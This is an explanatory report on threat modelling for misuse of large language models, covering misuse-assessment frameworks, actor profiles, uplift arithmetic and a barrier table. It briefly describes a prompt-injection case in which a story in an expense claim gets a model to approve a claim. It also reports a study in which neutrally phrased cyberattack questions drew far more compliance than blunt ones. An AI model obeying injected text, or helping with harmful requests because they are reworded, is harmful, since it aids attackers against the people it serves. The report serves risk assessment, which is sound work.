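# Threat modelling for harms from large language models: who would misuse them, what stands in their way, and whether a model removes those barriers

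## What a misuse assessment asks

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can list facts about a dangerous pathogen, including what disease it causes, how it spreads and where past outbreaks began. Reading these facts may not bring anyone closer to causing an outbreak. The reader could have found them in a library, and would still need a motive, materials, money and laboratory skill, and would have to get past suppliers, colleagues and police who might notice. A misuse assessment is meant to determine whether a particular model brings anyone closer to causing a particular harm. It is built around a threat model, a written account of who might cause the harm, by what steps, and against what defences.

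The two questions are easy to confuse. In June 2023, Soice and colleagues described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in a preprint. Chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students and gave some instructions for making them. The preprint drew attention from policymakers and journalists. But as Goldstein and Sastry point out in *The PPOu Framework* (2024), the exercise did not test whether the chatbots did better than Google, so it couldn't show that they had added anything. In their view, follow-up work that did make the comparison produced less clear-cut results.

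The wider literature had the same weakness. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) found that general concern about misuse was common but rigorous research on it was much scarcer. For biological and chemical weapons, the paper called for explicit threat models. It also called for machine learning researchers to work with people who study terrorism and mass killing, and to find out what currently limits the rate and severity of attacks, which can't be learned by testing a model.

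### Two meanings of threat modelling

In software security, "LLM threat modelling" usually means working out what could go wrong with a system that contains a language model, which is a different task from assessing misuse. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* describes the general practice as studying representations of a system, such as diagrams, for security and privacy problems. *PHANTOM-B*, by the security consultant Adam Shostack (2026), lists eight threats for companies that build products on language models. They include bad training data, over-reliance on the model's output, and prompt injection, where text that the system should treat as data acts as an instruction. In his example, a company uses a model to process expense claims, and an employee adds a story to a claim about a grandmother who found it wiser to approve the occasional out-of-policy expense.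 If there is no other control, the model approves the employee's stay at the Ritz. In November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, focusing on agentic systems, which take actions as well as produce text.

In that tradition, the attacker targets the model or the product around it. The subject here is harm that people do *with* a model. The model may work exactly as its developer intended, and the victim is usually someone other than the developer. The two subjects overlap when someone attacks a model in order to misuse it, by stealing its parameters or finding a way round its refusals. A misuse assessor cares about the theft because of what the thief can do next.

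Misuse assessment borrowed a good deal from the older practice of software threat modelling. Shostack developed four questions for software teams between 2006 and 2014, and *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains their wording. The questions also apply to misuse, though imperfectly.

A software team can answer "What are we working on?" with a diagram of its own product, but a misuse assessor has to describe both the model and the part of the world it enters, most of which belongs to other people. To answer "What can go wrong?", the assessor has to identify a threat actor, meaning a person, group or state that might deliberately use the model to cause harm. Shostack worded "What are we going to do about it?" loosely so that a team could accept or transfer a risk as well as fix it. The loose wording also suits misuse, because some of the best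 remedies, such as email filters, are outside the developer's control. "Did we do a good job?" is the hardest question to adapt, because if a year passes without an attack, outsiders can't tell whether a safeguard stopped one or nobody planned one.

The other inheritance is the idea of risk as likelihood combined with impact. The glossary in NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives risk as a composite of how probable a harm is and how large it would be. ("Dual-use" means useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, and large language models are the best-known kind.) The simplest composite is a product:

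risk = P × H

where P is the probability that the harm happens in some period and H is the size of the harm if it does. The product is handy and it also hides things. A one-in-a-thousand chance of hurting a million people comes to 1,000, and so does the certainty of hurting a thousand. Plenty of people would not treat those alike, which is a reason to report P and H separately as well as multiplied.

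### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

A *capability* is something a model can do, such as answer graduate-level virology questions or find a flaw in a program. A capability evaluation tests whether the model can do it, but does not compare people who have the model with people who don't.

The *baseline* is whatever tools, people and information an actor would use without the model under assessment. *Uplift* is the improvement in an actor's success, speed, scale or cost that comes from using the model on top of that baseline. *Marginal risk* is the risk the model adds beyond the baseline. With a subscript 0 for the world without the model and 1 for the world with it:

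marginal risk = P₁H₁ − P₀H₀

A *barrier* is anything that makes the harm harder to carry out, such as missing skill, lack of money, the law, or the chance of getting caught. A *safeguard* is a barrier that the developer adds to prevent misuse, such as refusals, filters, monitoring, or restricted access. If it works, it lowers P₁ or H₁.

A model that gives an actor uplift doesn't necessarily add marginal risk to the world. For example, a model might help a fraudster write much better phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. But Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that existing filters detect such emails whether a person or a machine wrote them. To the extent that the filters work, the fraudster has gained uplift but the public faces little extra risk.

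An example with invented, purely illustrative numbers shows how far a test score can stray from risk. Suppose a harm requires four tasks: learning what to do, getting the materials, doing the hands-on work, and avoiding detection. Without any model, an actor's chance at each task, given success at the earlier ones, is 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.5. The chance of getting through the whole chain is

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one in 500.

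Model A scores 90% on a written biology exam. It raises the chance of success at the first task from 0.8 to 0.96 and changes nothing else, so the chance of completing the whole chain rises from 0.002 to 0.0024. Model B scores only 60%, but it is good at helping a novice work out why a procedure failed, and it raises the chance of success at the hands-on task from 0.05 to 0.10. The chance of completing the chain then rises from 0.002 to 0.004. Despite its lower exam score, Model B adds five times as much per attempt as Model A (0.002 compared with 0.0004).

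Suppose that ten people a year would attempt this harm anyway. With no model, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.002 = 0.02 a year. Model B raises that to 0.04. If Model A is so easy to use that ten more people attempt the harm, the expected number is 20 × 0.0024 = 0.048, which makes Model A the more dangerous of the two. This calculation doesn't use the exam score. By itself, a capability score is little more than a clue to how much one of the four numbers might change.

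NIST points out that causing harm to public safety often requires a series of tasks, that a model may help with only some of them, and that controls on physical materials may affect the outcome far more than the model does.

### Three frameworks

Three documents from 2024 and early 2025 organise most of this work. They overlap a lot, but their authors wrote them for different purposes.

Kapoor and colleagues were writing about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Research on the dangers of these models had become contentious, and they thought part of the reason was that each study covered a different portion of the problem. So they set out six steps that a full analysis would contain. The assessor

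1. identifies the threat, including the likely actors and their resources;
2. describes the risk that already exists without open models;
3. describes the defences that already exist;
4. looks for evidence of marginal risk;
5. considers how easily defenders could adapt;
6. states the uncertainties and assumptions.

The assessment doesn't consider evidence about the model itself until step four. The group checked seven earlier studies against the list and found six incomplete. They added that this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient by themselves to show that open models had increased the risk.

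They then tried the steps on two cases, with opposite results. One was sexual imagery altered to show real people without their consent. The existing risk was already substantial, since people had long used Photoshop for this and a single Telegram bot running older techniques had produced over 100,000 such images. Open image models still added considerably to the risk, because users could tune them to depict a specific person, non-experts could run the result on an ordinary laptop, and the guardrails were easy to remove. Defence also looked hard, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

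The other case was automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security flaws. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low because attackers had used such tools for years, and defenders could use the new ones too, with better access to their own systems. That judgement was about the models of early 2024, not current ones. They also stated its assumptions, which were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. The sixth step is useful because anyone who redoes the analysis now knows which assumptions to check first.

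The paper acknowledges that its framework can't weigh the benefits of release against the risk, or account for what would be lost by not releasing a model. It can't cover risks that nobody has thought of. It can show where developers and platforms would need to cooperate, but it won't ensure that they do. A more important gap for someone writing an assessment is that step four calls for evidence of marginal risk but gives no procedure for producing it.

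Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, of OpenAI, offer a framework for assessing a particular malicious use of a particular system. In a preliminary stage, the assessor chooses which malicious uses to worry about, for example by asking experts or reviewing past incidents. The framework is named after the three stages that follow: Plausibility, Performance and Observed use.

Plausibility is whether X can do Y even once. Testers usually assess it by red-teaming, which means playing the part of an adversary. A near miss can count, since an improved version of the system might succeed. A failure is hard to interpret, because X may be incapable of Y, or the testers may not have found the right prompt or given it the right tools. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem, where elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance. They don't think anyone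 can fully solve it.

Performance is how well a model does a harmful task, including how reliably and cheaply it does it and how much better it is than the alternatives. Uplift is assessed at this stage. In one field experiment, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The offices answered the machine-written letters only a few percent less often. This is much better evidence about the danger of faked public opinion than one convincing letter would be.

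At the last stage, the assessor looks for evidence that people use X for Y in practice, and asks what exactly they do with it, who they are, and how often it happens. Expectations formed before release are often wrong. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. Instead, criminals used it to hide from the police. Observed use is the most direct evidence of the three, but it is biased, since the misuse that comes to light may not be typical. Assessors can also test plausibility before release, whereas evidence of actual misuse mostly turns up after someone has had the chance to do damage.

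Goldstein and Sastry deliberately leave out mitigation and prevention. They focus on how likely a harm is and discuss its severity only briefly. They also mainly discuss people using AI systems rather than systems that act by themselves, a choice that was easier to justify in 2024 than it is now.

NIST's guidelines are the broadest, because they are written for developers who have to act on the assessment. They set seven objectives: identify the misuse risks, plan for them, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, mitigate it before deployment, monitor for misuse and respond to it, and disclose these practices. Work on the first objective begins before training. The developer forecasts the planned model's capabilities from similar models already in use, and writes threat profiles (each an actor, a chain of tasks, the model's part in them and the resulting harm). For each profile, the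 developer estimates likelihood and impact relative to the tools that actors already have.

NIST suggests starting with tests that need few resources, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and running more intensive tests where the first results are worrying or unclear. Before release, the developer estimates the risk that remains with safeguards in place. It should consider leaving a margin of safety, because people keep finding ways to misuse a model after its release. If the risk is still too high, the developer changes or delays the release.

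NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is too much based on its own tolerance, so in practice a lot depends on the thresholds that companies set. The seven objectives call for estimates of likelihood and impact but give no formula for deriving either from test results. NIST excludes accidents and smaller specialised models from the scope, although it acknowledges that people can misuse those models too.

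The table shows where each framework handles the main parts of an assessment.

| Part of the assessment | Kapoor and colleagues | Goldstein and Sastry | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the harm and the actor | Step 1 | Preliminary stage | Objective 1 |
| Describe existing risk and defences | Steps 2 and 3 | Mostly as rival tools, under Performance | Objective 1 |
| Test what the model can do | No method | Plausibility and Performance | Objective 4 |
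| Compare with the baseline | Step 4 | Performance | Objective 1 |
| Consider new defences | Step 5 | Out of scope | Objectives 2 and 5 |
| Look for real misuse | Part of the evidence in step 4 | Observed use | Objective 6 |
| Weigh the benefits of release | Out of scope | Out of scope | Partly, through risk tolerance |
| Decide whether to release | Out of scope | Out of scope | Objective 5 |

The NIST document is a voluntary guideline and still a draft, though people may take it for a standard. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, issued the first version in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. NIST's notice of the second version, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, invited comments until 15 March 2025. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists its status from that date as "processing consultation" in *National Institute of Standards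 and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, and no final version appears to have followed. NIST has since published other reports in the series, numbered AI 800-3 and AI 800-4. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and has since been renamed again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page now describes it as a contact point for industry on testing and voluntary standards. The draft remains a useful checklist, but an assessor who cites it should call it the second public draft of January 2025 and shouldn't claim to "comply" with it.

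### The order of work

None of the three frameworks provides a method for every step from an initial concern to a decision, but together they suggest an order for the steps. In practice, people return to earlier steps. For example, a case of misuse discovered after release can lead testers to look for a capability that nobody had thought to check.

The assessor first describes the actor and the scenario, since a state laboratory and a lone amateur lack different things. The assessor then identifies the barriers in that actor's way and judges which of them a model could plausibly remove. The assessor must choose the comparison before any experiment begins, because that choice determines what the people without the model get to use. Only then is it worth measuring whether the model helps. The assessor next considers cost, because a fraudster whose success rate stays flat may still do far more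 damage if each attempt costs a hundredth as much. From these results, the assessor can estimate the risk, check the estimate against observed misuse, and decide whether to release the model, restrict it, add safeguards or wait.

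## Describing the scenario and the people who might attempt it

The kind of threat profile that NIST recommends must include the actor, the chain of tasks, the model's relevance to each task, and the harm. "Criminals could use this model for phishing" is a reasonable worry, but it is too vague to test because it leaves out which criminals are involved, what they would do after sending the email, and how much the victims would lose.

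One example is targeted email fraud, in which criminals trick a company's staff into paying a false invoice. The details in this profile are illustrative, except for the FBI's loss figures.

The actor is a group of four people who already live off email fraud. They want money and have no interest in publicity. The local police rarely pursue this kind of crime, so the group is willing to keep trying. They write poor English, can rent technical tools but not build them, and spend about $3,000 a month. The group targets companies with 50 to 500 employees that pay suppliers by bank transfer. About 200 similar groups are active.

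| Task | How the group does it now | What the model might change |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a company and learn who approves payments | Reads public web pages, about a day per company | Could cut the day to minutes |
| Reach that employee from a believable address | Buys what it needs from other criminals | Little |
| Make the request and answer questions about it | Reuses templates, and often gives up when the employee writes back | Could keep up a fluent exchange with many employees at once |
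| Get the payment approved | Hopes that a busy employee skips a check | Little if the company phones suppliers to confirm new bank details |
| Move the money before the bank recalls it | Pays other criminals a share | Little |

The harm is stolen money. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2023 records 21,489 complaints of this type of fraud, with losses of more than $2.9 billion, or about $135,000 per complaint. A few very large thefts raise that average, so the typical loss is probably smaller.

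The vague version has only "criminals", "phishing", "writes convincing emails" and "financial loss" under the same four headings. It isn't wrong, but it is too general to dispute. An investigator who read the full version might object that the people who move the money can handle only a few payments a week, in which case better emails wouldn't lead to much more fraud. A tester could see from it that a single well-written email is a poor test, because the group's difficulties start when the employee replies.

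The author also has to decide how finely to divide the chain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risk, keeps dividing a step until an expert could estimate it. Short steps are easier to match with tests, and they show where the difficulty lies. But they also commit the author to one route when real attackers may take another, and two experts asked about the same narrow step may be picturing different attacks. Murray and colleagues therefore leave out anything the attack could succeed without, which is why the table has no line for copying a supplier's logo.

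One capability may need several profiles. NIST's example is automated vulnerability discovery, which a criminal organisation and a state might use in quite different ways.

### Choosing a manageable set

A developer could write thousands of profiles, and might have time to study a dozen properly. Murray and colleagues describe each scenario by its actor, its target and its method of attack, which they call a vector. They prefer to take the options from established lists, so that other people can repeat the exercise. For cyber attacks, they use five levels of attacker defined by the research organisation RAND, the American and British governments' lists of critical infrastructure sectors, and a set of attack types drawn from real incidents. These produce 560 combinations. (Five levels of attacker, the 16 sectors on the American list and seven attack types would give that total.)

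They then narrow the list by favouring combinations that have been common in the past and removing unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites. Among the rest, they look for scenarios where a model might give attackers an ability they lacked, let them do much more of what they already do, or make a new kind of attack possible. Cyber security experts check the choices.

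The same method works on a small scale. Suppose an assessor of email fraud lists three actors (a beginner, an established group and a state agency), four targets (private individuals, small companies, large companies and government departments) and two methods (a false invoice and a long conversation that builds trust). This gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. Removing state agencies that target individuals or small companies leaves 20. Removing false invoices sent to private individuals, few of whom pay invoices from suppliers, leaves 18. The assessor might choose four of these. One would surely be an established group holding long conversations with private individuals, because a model could let the group run hundreds at once.

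Pruning scenarios by past experience throws out whatever hasn't happened yet. Murray and colleagues partly correct for this by deliberately including some novel scenarios. The lists used to generate scenarios can also leave some out. A list of infrastructure sectors has no entry for a pensioner at home, so a grid built on it will never include a romance scam.

An assessor can look for gaps in the set of scenarios by holding back some real incidents before building it, then trying to place them in it. If three out of 20 don't fit, the assessor can look for what those three have in common. Someone who hasn't seen the grid can also start from the harm and work backwards through the ways it could come about. Neither check will find a kind of attack that nobody has imagined. NIST asks developers to record how they selected their profiles, why they think the coverage is adequate, and how they will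 update the list. The record should also include each discarded scenario and the reason for dropping it, because a new model may make that reason out of date.

### Breaking down the actor

NIST tells assessors to consider actors' motivations, their willingness and capacity to do harm, and how many there may be. Capacity is easier to assess if it is split into skill and resources, because a language model can supply some kinds of skill but can't provide a laboratory or money.

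Motivation also differs from willingness. Many people would like a stranger's money, but far fewer would risk prison for it. A political group may want its enemies dead but avoid a method that would disgust its own supporters. A model that explains how to do something doesn't directly affect motivation or willingness, though it might affect willingness indirectly if it makes a crime look easier or safer.

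A common mistake is to write about a single generic "bad actor". Assessors tend to give this actor the most dangerous features of several different groups, such as a fanatic's motives, a state's laboratory and the large numbers of ordinary fraudsters. Few if any real people fit that description. The mistake can also make a model look safer than it is. If the generic actor is a complete beginner, the assessor will miss the risk from a model that doesn't help beginners but saves a trained specialist six months.

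Threat models usually sort potential attackers into tiers by skill. OpenAI used three tiers in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), its report on the staged release of GPT-2. The lowest tier was people with little skill or money, who might be motivated by ideology or curiosity. The middle tier was people with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product. The highest tier was "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state.

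The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), used much the same scale. The team monitored online forums to learn about the lower tiers, and consulted professional threat analysts about the top tier, which doesn't discuss its plans in public. The analysts saw no discernible change in these groups' operations since GPT-2. They thought that language models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had shown convincingly that they were better than existing ways of producing text. These findings are now only of historical interest, but using different methods to study different tiers still makes sense.

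For cyber operations, many assessors now use the five operational capacity levels from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024).

| Level | Typical operation | Rough upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts, such as a hobbyist trying many targets at random | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
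| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people with varied expertise, a year, $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

The levels describe operations rather than people. An intelligence agency capable of an OC5 operation will commit far fewer resources to a minor target. The levels also combine skill, time and money, so an assessor who thinks a model supplies only skill has to separate the three. They leave out motive, too. RAND drew them up to help AI companies protect their models from theft, where the assessor can assume that someone wants to steal.

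Which level matters depends on the target. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the systems around it in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% were linked to states. That proportion would mislead an assessor studying invoice fraud, which different people commit.

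### How offenders choose a method

Criminologists have long treated offenders as people who make choices, often hasty ones, about effort, risk and reward. In *Understanding Crime Displacement* (1987), Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke argued that types of offence differ in the skill and time they require, their danger and their likely reward, and that these differences attract some offenders and put off others. A burglar who is kept out by better locks won't necessarily turn to fraud and, by the same reasoning, a fraudster who gains access to a model that is good at chemistry won't necessarily turn to poisoning.

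Research on terrorism has reached similar conclusions. Bruce Hoffman's *Inside Terrorism* (1998) described terrorists as radical in their politics but conservative in their methods, relying mostly on guns and bombs. In *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006), Clarke and Graeme Newman listed the properties that make a weapon attractive. Several of these favour simple and familiar weapons, such as being easy to obtain, reliable, uncomplicated and reasonably safe for the user. A failed attack wastes months of work and may put the whole group in prison. An attack with a knife or a vehicle needs no rehearsal, and attackers have plenty of earlier examples to copy.

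Terrorists do not always choose the simplest method, and an assessor who assumed they did would have missed the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Aum had money, trained scientists and a leader preoccupied with the end of the world, and it was drawn to exotic weapons. In the early 1990s it repeatedly attempted biological attacks, which are not known to have killed anyone. In 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Aum was unusual, however, and an assessor who treated it as typical would have been wrong about nearly every other group.

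Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, made the most prominent recent official statement about terrorists' use of AI in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) quotes him on "terrorists seeking to exploit AI to improve reconnaissance and attack methodologies". Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that MI5 has caught potential attackers trying to do this, but that McCallum's greatest concern about misuse was that terrorists might use AI to develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. According to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), he added that AI's potential to help make such weapons had not yet been realised. He also worried that AI could make relatively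 unskilled attackers more capable if governments did not put effective guardrails in place.

An assessor should split this into two profiles, because the evidence for them is different. In the first, someone plans a familiar type of attack and uses a model to prepare. MI5 has seen people try that, although it is unclear from the public accounts whether the model helped them. The second profile, the biological one, is a warning about what could happen. It may well deserve more attention because the harm would be so much larger, but the arrests are not evidence for it.

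### How rare is the dangerous combination?

Very few people want to kill on a huge scale, and very few have the technical skill to try. If the two traits were unrelated, almost nobody would have both. Suppose that one person in a million has the intent and one in 10,000 has enough skill to make a serious attempt. (These figures, and the ones that follow from them, are purely illustrative.) In a world of eight billion people, the expected number with both is

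8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.8.

The traits may be related, however. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found in *Engineers of Jihad* (2016) that engineers were heavily over-represented among Islamist radicals. This weakens the assumption that technically educated people rarely become violent extremists, though it doesn't mean that engineers are dangerous, and an engineering degree doesn't train anyone in weapons. If intent were ten times as common among skilled people, the expected number would be eight. Intent could also be less common among them, since years of scientific training might weed out people who are too unstable to plan anything.

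A group can combine the two traits without finding them in one person, as Aum did, but someone acting alone has no chemist or programmer to turn to. If a model can stand in for the missing specialist, it will help that person more than it helps an organisation that has already recruited one. This gives some importance to a change McCallum described in an earlier annual speech. techUK's *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update* reports that individuals and smaller groups had become the main focus of investigations, and that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attacks since the start of 2020.

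Those who worry most about catastrophic misuse accept that few people would attempt it, but argue that one may be enough. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), used the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, and argued that a large population will probably always include some. If a technology ever let a small group or an individual cause mass destruction easily, the good sense of everyone else would offer little protection.

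Suppose a model raises the share of people with enough skill from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The expected number of people with both traits then rises from 0.8 to 80. If each of them has a 1% chance per year of attempting an attack, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills a million people, expected deaths rise from 80 to 8,000 a year. The chance of a successful attack in any given year is still below 1%, so decades could pass without one.

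This argument is a good reason not to dismiss a threat merely because few people would attempt it. Its weak point is the step from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The claim that one person is enough assumes that this person can complete every stage, including those that require materials and practical skill, which a model may do little to provide. No one has measured the share of people with the intent either, so the estimate could be off by a factor of a hundred in either direction. The argument also applies only to very large harms. One more email fraudster makes hardly any difference, so for fraud the assessor needs to know about the typical offender and can ignore the rarest.

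### State scientists, insiders and careless users

The usual picture of a threat actor is an outsider who lacks knowledge. Three other kinds of people don't fit it.

A scientist in a state weapons programme has training, colleagues, materials and legal protection at home. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. A chatbot that explains the basics would not help such a scientist, though a model that speeds up expert research might. The main restraints on the state are fear of retaliation, fear that the weapon would spread to its own population, and whatever respect it has for treaties. A test of whether novices can follow a protocol is therefore almost useless for assessing the threat from state programmes.

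Insiders already have legitimate access. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence scientist, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before he could stand trial, and a 2011 review by the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the skills and access that most assessments assume an attacker lacks.

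NIST tells model developers to consider that one of their own employees might act maliciously or work with an outside attacker. It also tells them to consider limiting staff access to the model's parameters or requiring two people to approve that access. Such an employee might get at a version with no safeguards, and an estimate that relies on refusals would not apply to that version. In the email fraud profile, the insider could work for the target. If a clerk in the company's accounts department tells the group which invoices are due, the group no longer needs the model to research the company.

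A careless user has no harmful motive but can still cause harm. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had unexpectedly made a mouse virus much deadlier to mice. With a language model, someone might build and publish a hacking tool to demonstrate a point, or follow a suggestion in the laboratory without noticing the danger. Evidence that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic isn't reassuring about this risk, because a great many people are occasionally careless. Careless users aren't threat actors in the sense used here, which requires intent, but an assessor who leaves them out should say so and make sure that someone else is covering them.

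### Will attackers use the tool?

Someone with the motive, the skill and access to a capable model may still not use it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), then at Cisco, argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that tests of models' hacking abilities ignore this possibility. They point out that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate its frequency and consequences. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) identifies a hazard but only partly indicates how often it will occur, because that also depends on whether attackers adopt the model.

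They expect adoption to depend on whether the tool cuts costs, lets an attacker reach many more victims, and can be used by people with little expertise, and on whether the attack still gets past existing defences. To judge the impact, they ask who the adopters are and how much harm they want to do, whether the tool makes a new type of attack possible, and whether it brings in more attackers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda used phishing as an example of how a capability can be a misleading sign of harm. Language models seemed to meet all four conditions for adoption, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. Losing this service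 apparently hurt phishers more than language models had helped them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda inferred that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck, the step that accounts for much of an operation's difficulty or cost.

The inference is plausible, but the figures are a weak test of it. Gangs could have replaced their human writers with a model without sending any more emails, and victims don't report fraud they never notice. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves mention another explanation, that criminals were adopting the tools gradually.

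Their other explanation is Cormac Herley's 2012 argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose. A ridiculous story drives away sceptical readers at once, so the scammer spends time only on the most gullible. If Herley is right, researchers who test how convincingly a model writes emails are measuring a quality that these scammers don't want. Analysts make this mistake when they assume that an adversary thinks as they do. Security researchers value elegance and technical difficulty, whereas a criminal may care mainly about how many hours the job takes.

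The field had made a similar mistake before. A 2013 paper, since cited more than 18,000 times, showed that tiny, calculated changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals successfully using the technique to cause harm, and people who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

The researchers based their own case study on a known attacker behaviour, asking a chatbot for help with small technical jobs. They wrote 100 questions about common attack techniques, phrased neutrally, as a working programmer might put them, and ran each one five times on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and gave correct answers to 55% (Claude), 52% (GPT-4) and 33% (Gemini). When the researchers stated the malicious purpose openly, compliance fell to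 between 64% and 81%. The models complied with only 8% to 34% of a set of blunt requests for help with cybercrime from an older benchmark. A developer that tested its safeguards only on the blunt requests would have badly overestimated them.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, even though the models almost never refused and were correct about half the time. In their judgement, the models' help made attackers somewhat faster at using known techniques, but it did not add new techniques, cut costs sharply, let attackers target many more victims, or enable complete novices to carry out whole attacks.

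These ratings are the judgement of two people, and no attackers took part in the study. The questions also left out some stages, including the initial break-in. All three models are now far out of date, and by October 2026 McCallum was describing AI as "already supercharging" some threats, especially in cyber security, according to CNN. The low estimate of adoption therefore shouldn't be reused. The questions are still the right ones, though, and the two raters listed changes that would raise their estimate, including a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training and widely available software to automate the later stages of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

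They also consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will take up, so testers should measure as many as possible and treat the results as an early warning. They concede that their list of factors is incomplete, but answer that researchers can't study everything and need some way to set priorities. A developer can act on both positions by running cheap tests on many capabilities and saving the expensive work for those that attackers have a reason to use.

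### The number of attackers can change

A model's largest effect may be to change how many people attempt a harm. Assessors often leave this out by estimating how many people attempt it today and using the same number for the world with the model. Murray and colleagues instead estimate the number of actors separately from the number of attempts each makes in a year. They then ask experts how a model would change both, and to consider whether it would attract less sophisticated people who currently stay out.

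A simple version of the economics of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968, shows how this can happen. A person who weighs the matter up will attempt a crime if

s × G > C + q × F

where s is the chance of success, G the gain, C the cost in time and money, q the chance of punishment and F how costly the punishment would be. Take a beginner who is considering email fraud, with illustrative figures of s = 2%, G = $10,000, q = 0.5% and F = $10,000. The expected gain is $200 and the expected punishment is $50. If learning the trade and running the campaign costs $300, the beginner stays out, because 200 is less than 350. If a model reduces that cost to $100, the beginner goes ahead, because 200 is more than 150. The chance that any one attempt succeeds hasn't changed at all. But if 1,000 people face roughly the same sums, most of them may start at about the same time.

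An uplift study would miss this effect because the experimenters decide who takes part. An assessor needs other evidence, such as how many people took up the same crime when an earlier tool made it easier.

The formula suits fraud better than mass murder, for which G has no sensible value. Even so, people rarely begin something they think is hopeless, so a model that made a plan look achievable could lead someone to attempt it even if the model's advice was wrong. Most of those attempts would fail, although a failed attempt can still hurt people. Online discussion is a poor guide to how often people attempt misuse. Before releasing GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers monitored forums and found that discussion of misusing language models rose and fell with media coverage. They found no successful deployments after the initial burst of interest in GPT-2.

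## Finding the barriers and testing which of them a model can remove

In the email fraud group's profile, the column for what a model might change reads "little" for three of the five tasks. Each of these entries is a claim about a barrier, and the assessor needs a way to check it. A fixed list of barriers helps, because people think first of the ones they know. A chemist asked what stops poisoners will probably talk about chemistry, and may forget that the poisoner also has to buy things, keep quiet and get near the victim.

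### A working list of barriers

Nine kinds of barrier cover most cases. What a model can do about each depends on whether it only produces text or works as an agent, connected to tools such as a web browser or a laboratory's ordering system.

| Barrier | What a text-producing model can change | What an agent with tools can add | What neither can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Finds, explains and translates what people have written down | Searches databases and runs specialist software | Facts that only a new experiment can settle |
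| Tacit knowledge, meaning skill learned by practice | Suggests why a procedure failed | Does the steps that happen on a computer, or sends them to an automated laboratory | Practised hands, or a team's shared experience |
| Materials and equipment | Explains what a job normally requires | Handles routine ordering | A permit, a controlled substance or a working machine |
| Money and time | Cuts hours of reading and writing | Does routine computer work, many jobs at once | The price of equipment, or the time a physical process takes |
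| Organisation and trust | Stands in for some missing specialists | Coordinates work that once needed several recruits | Loyalty and silence |
| Distribution to victims | Writes a different message for each target | Runs accounts and keeps up conversations | An audience that already trusts the sender |
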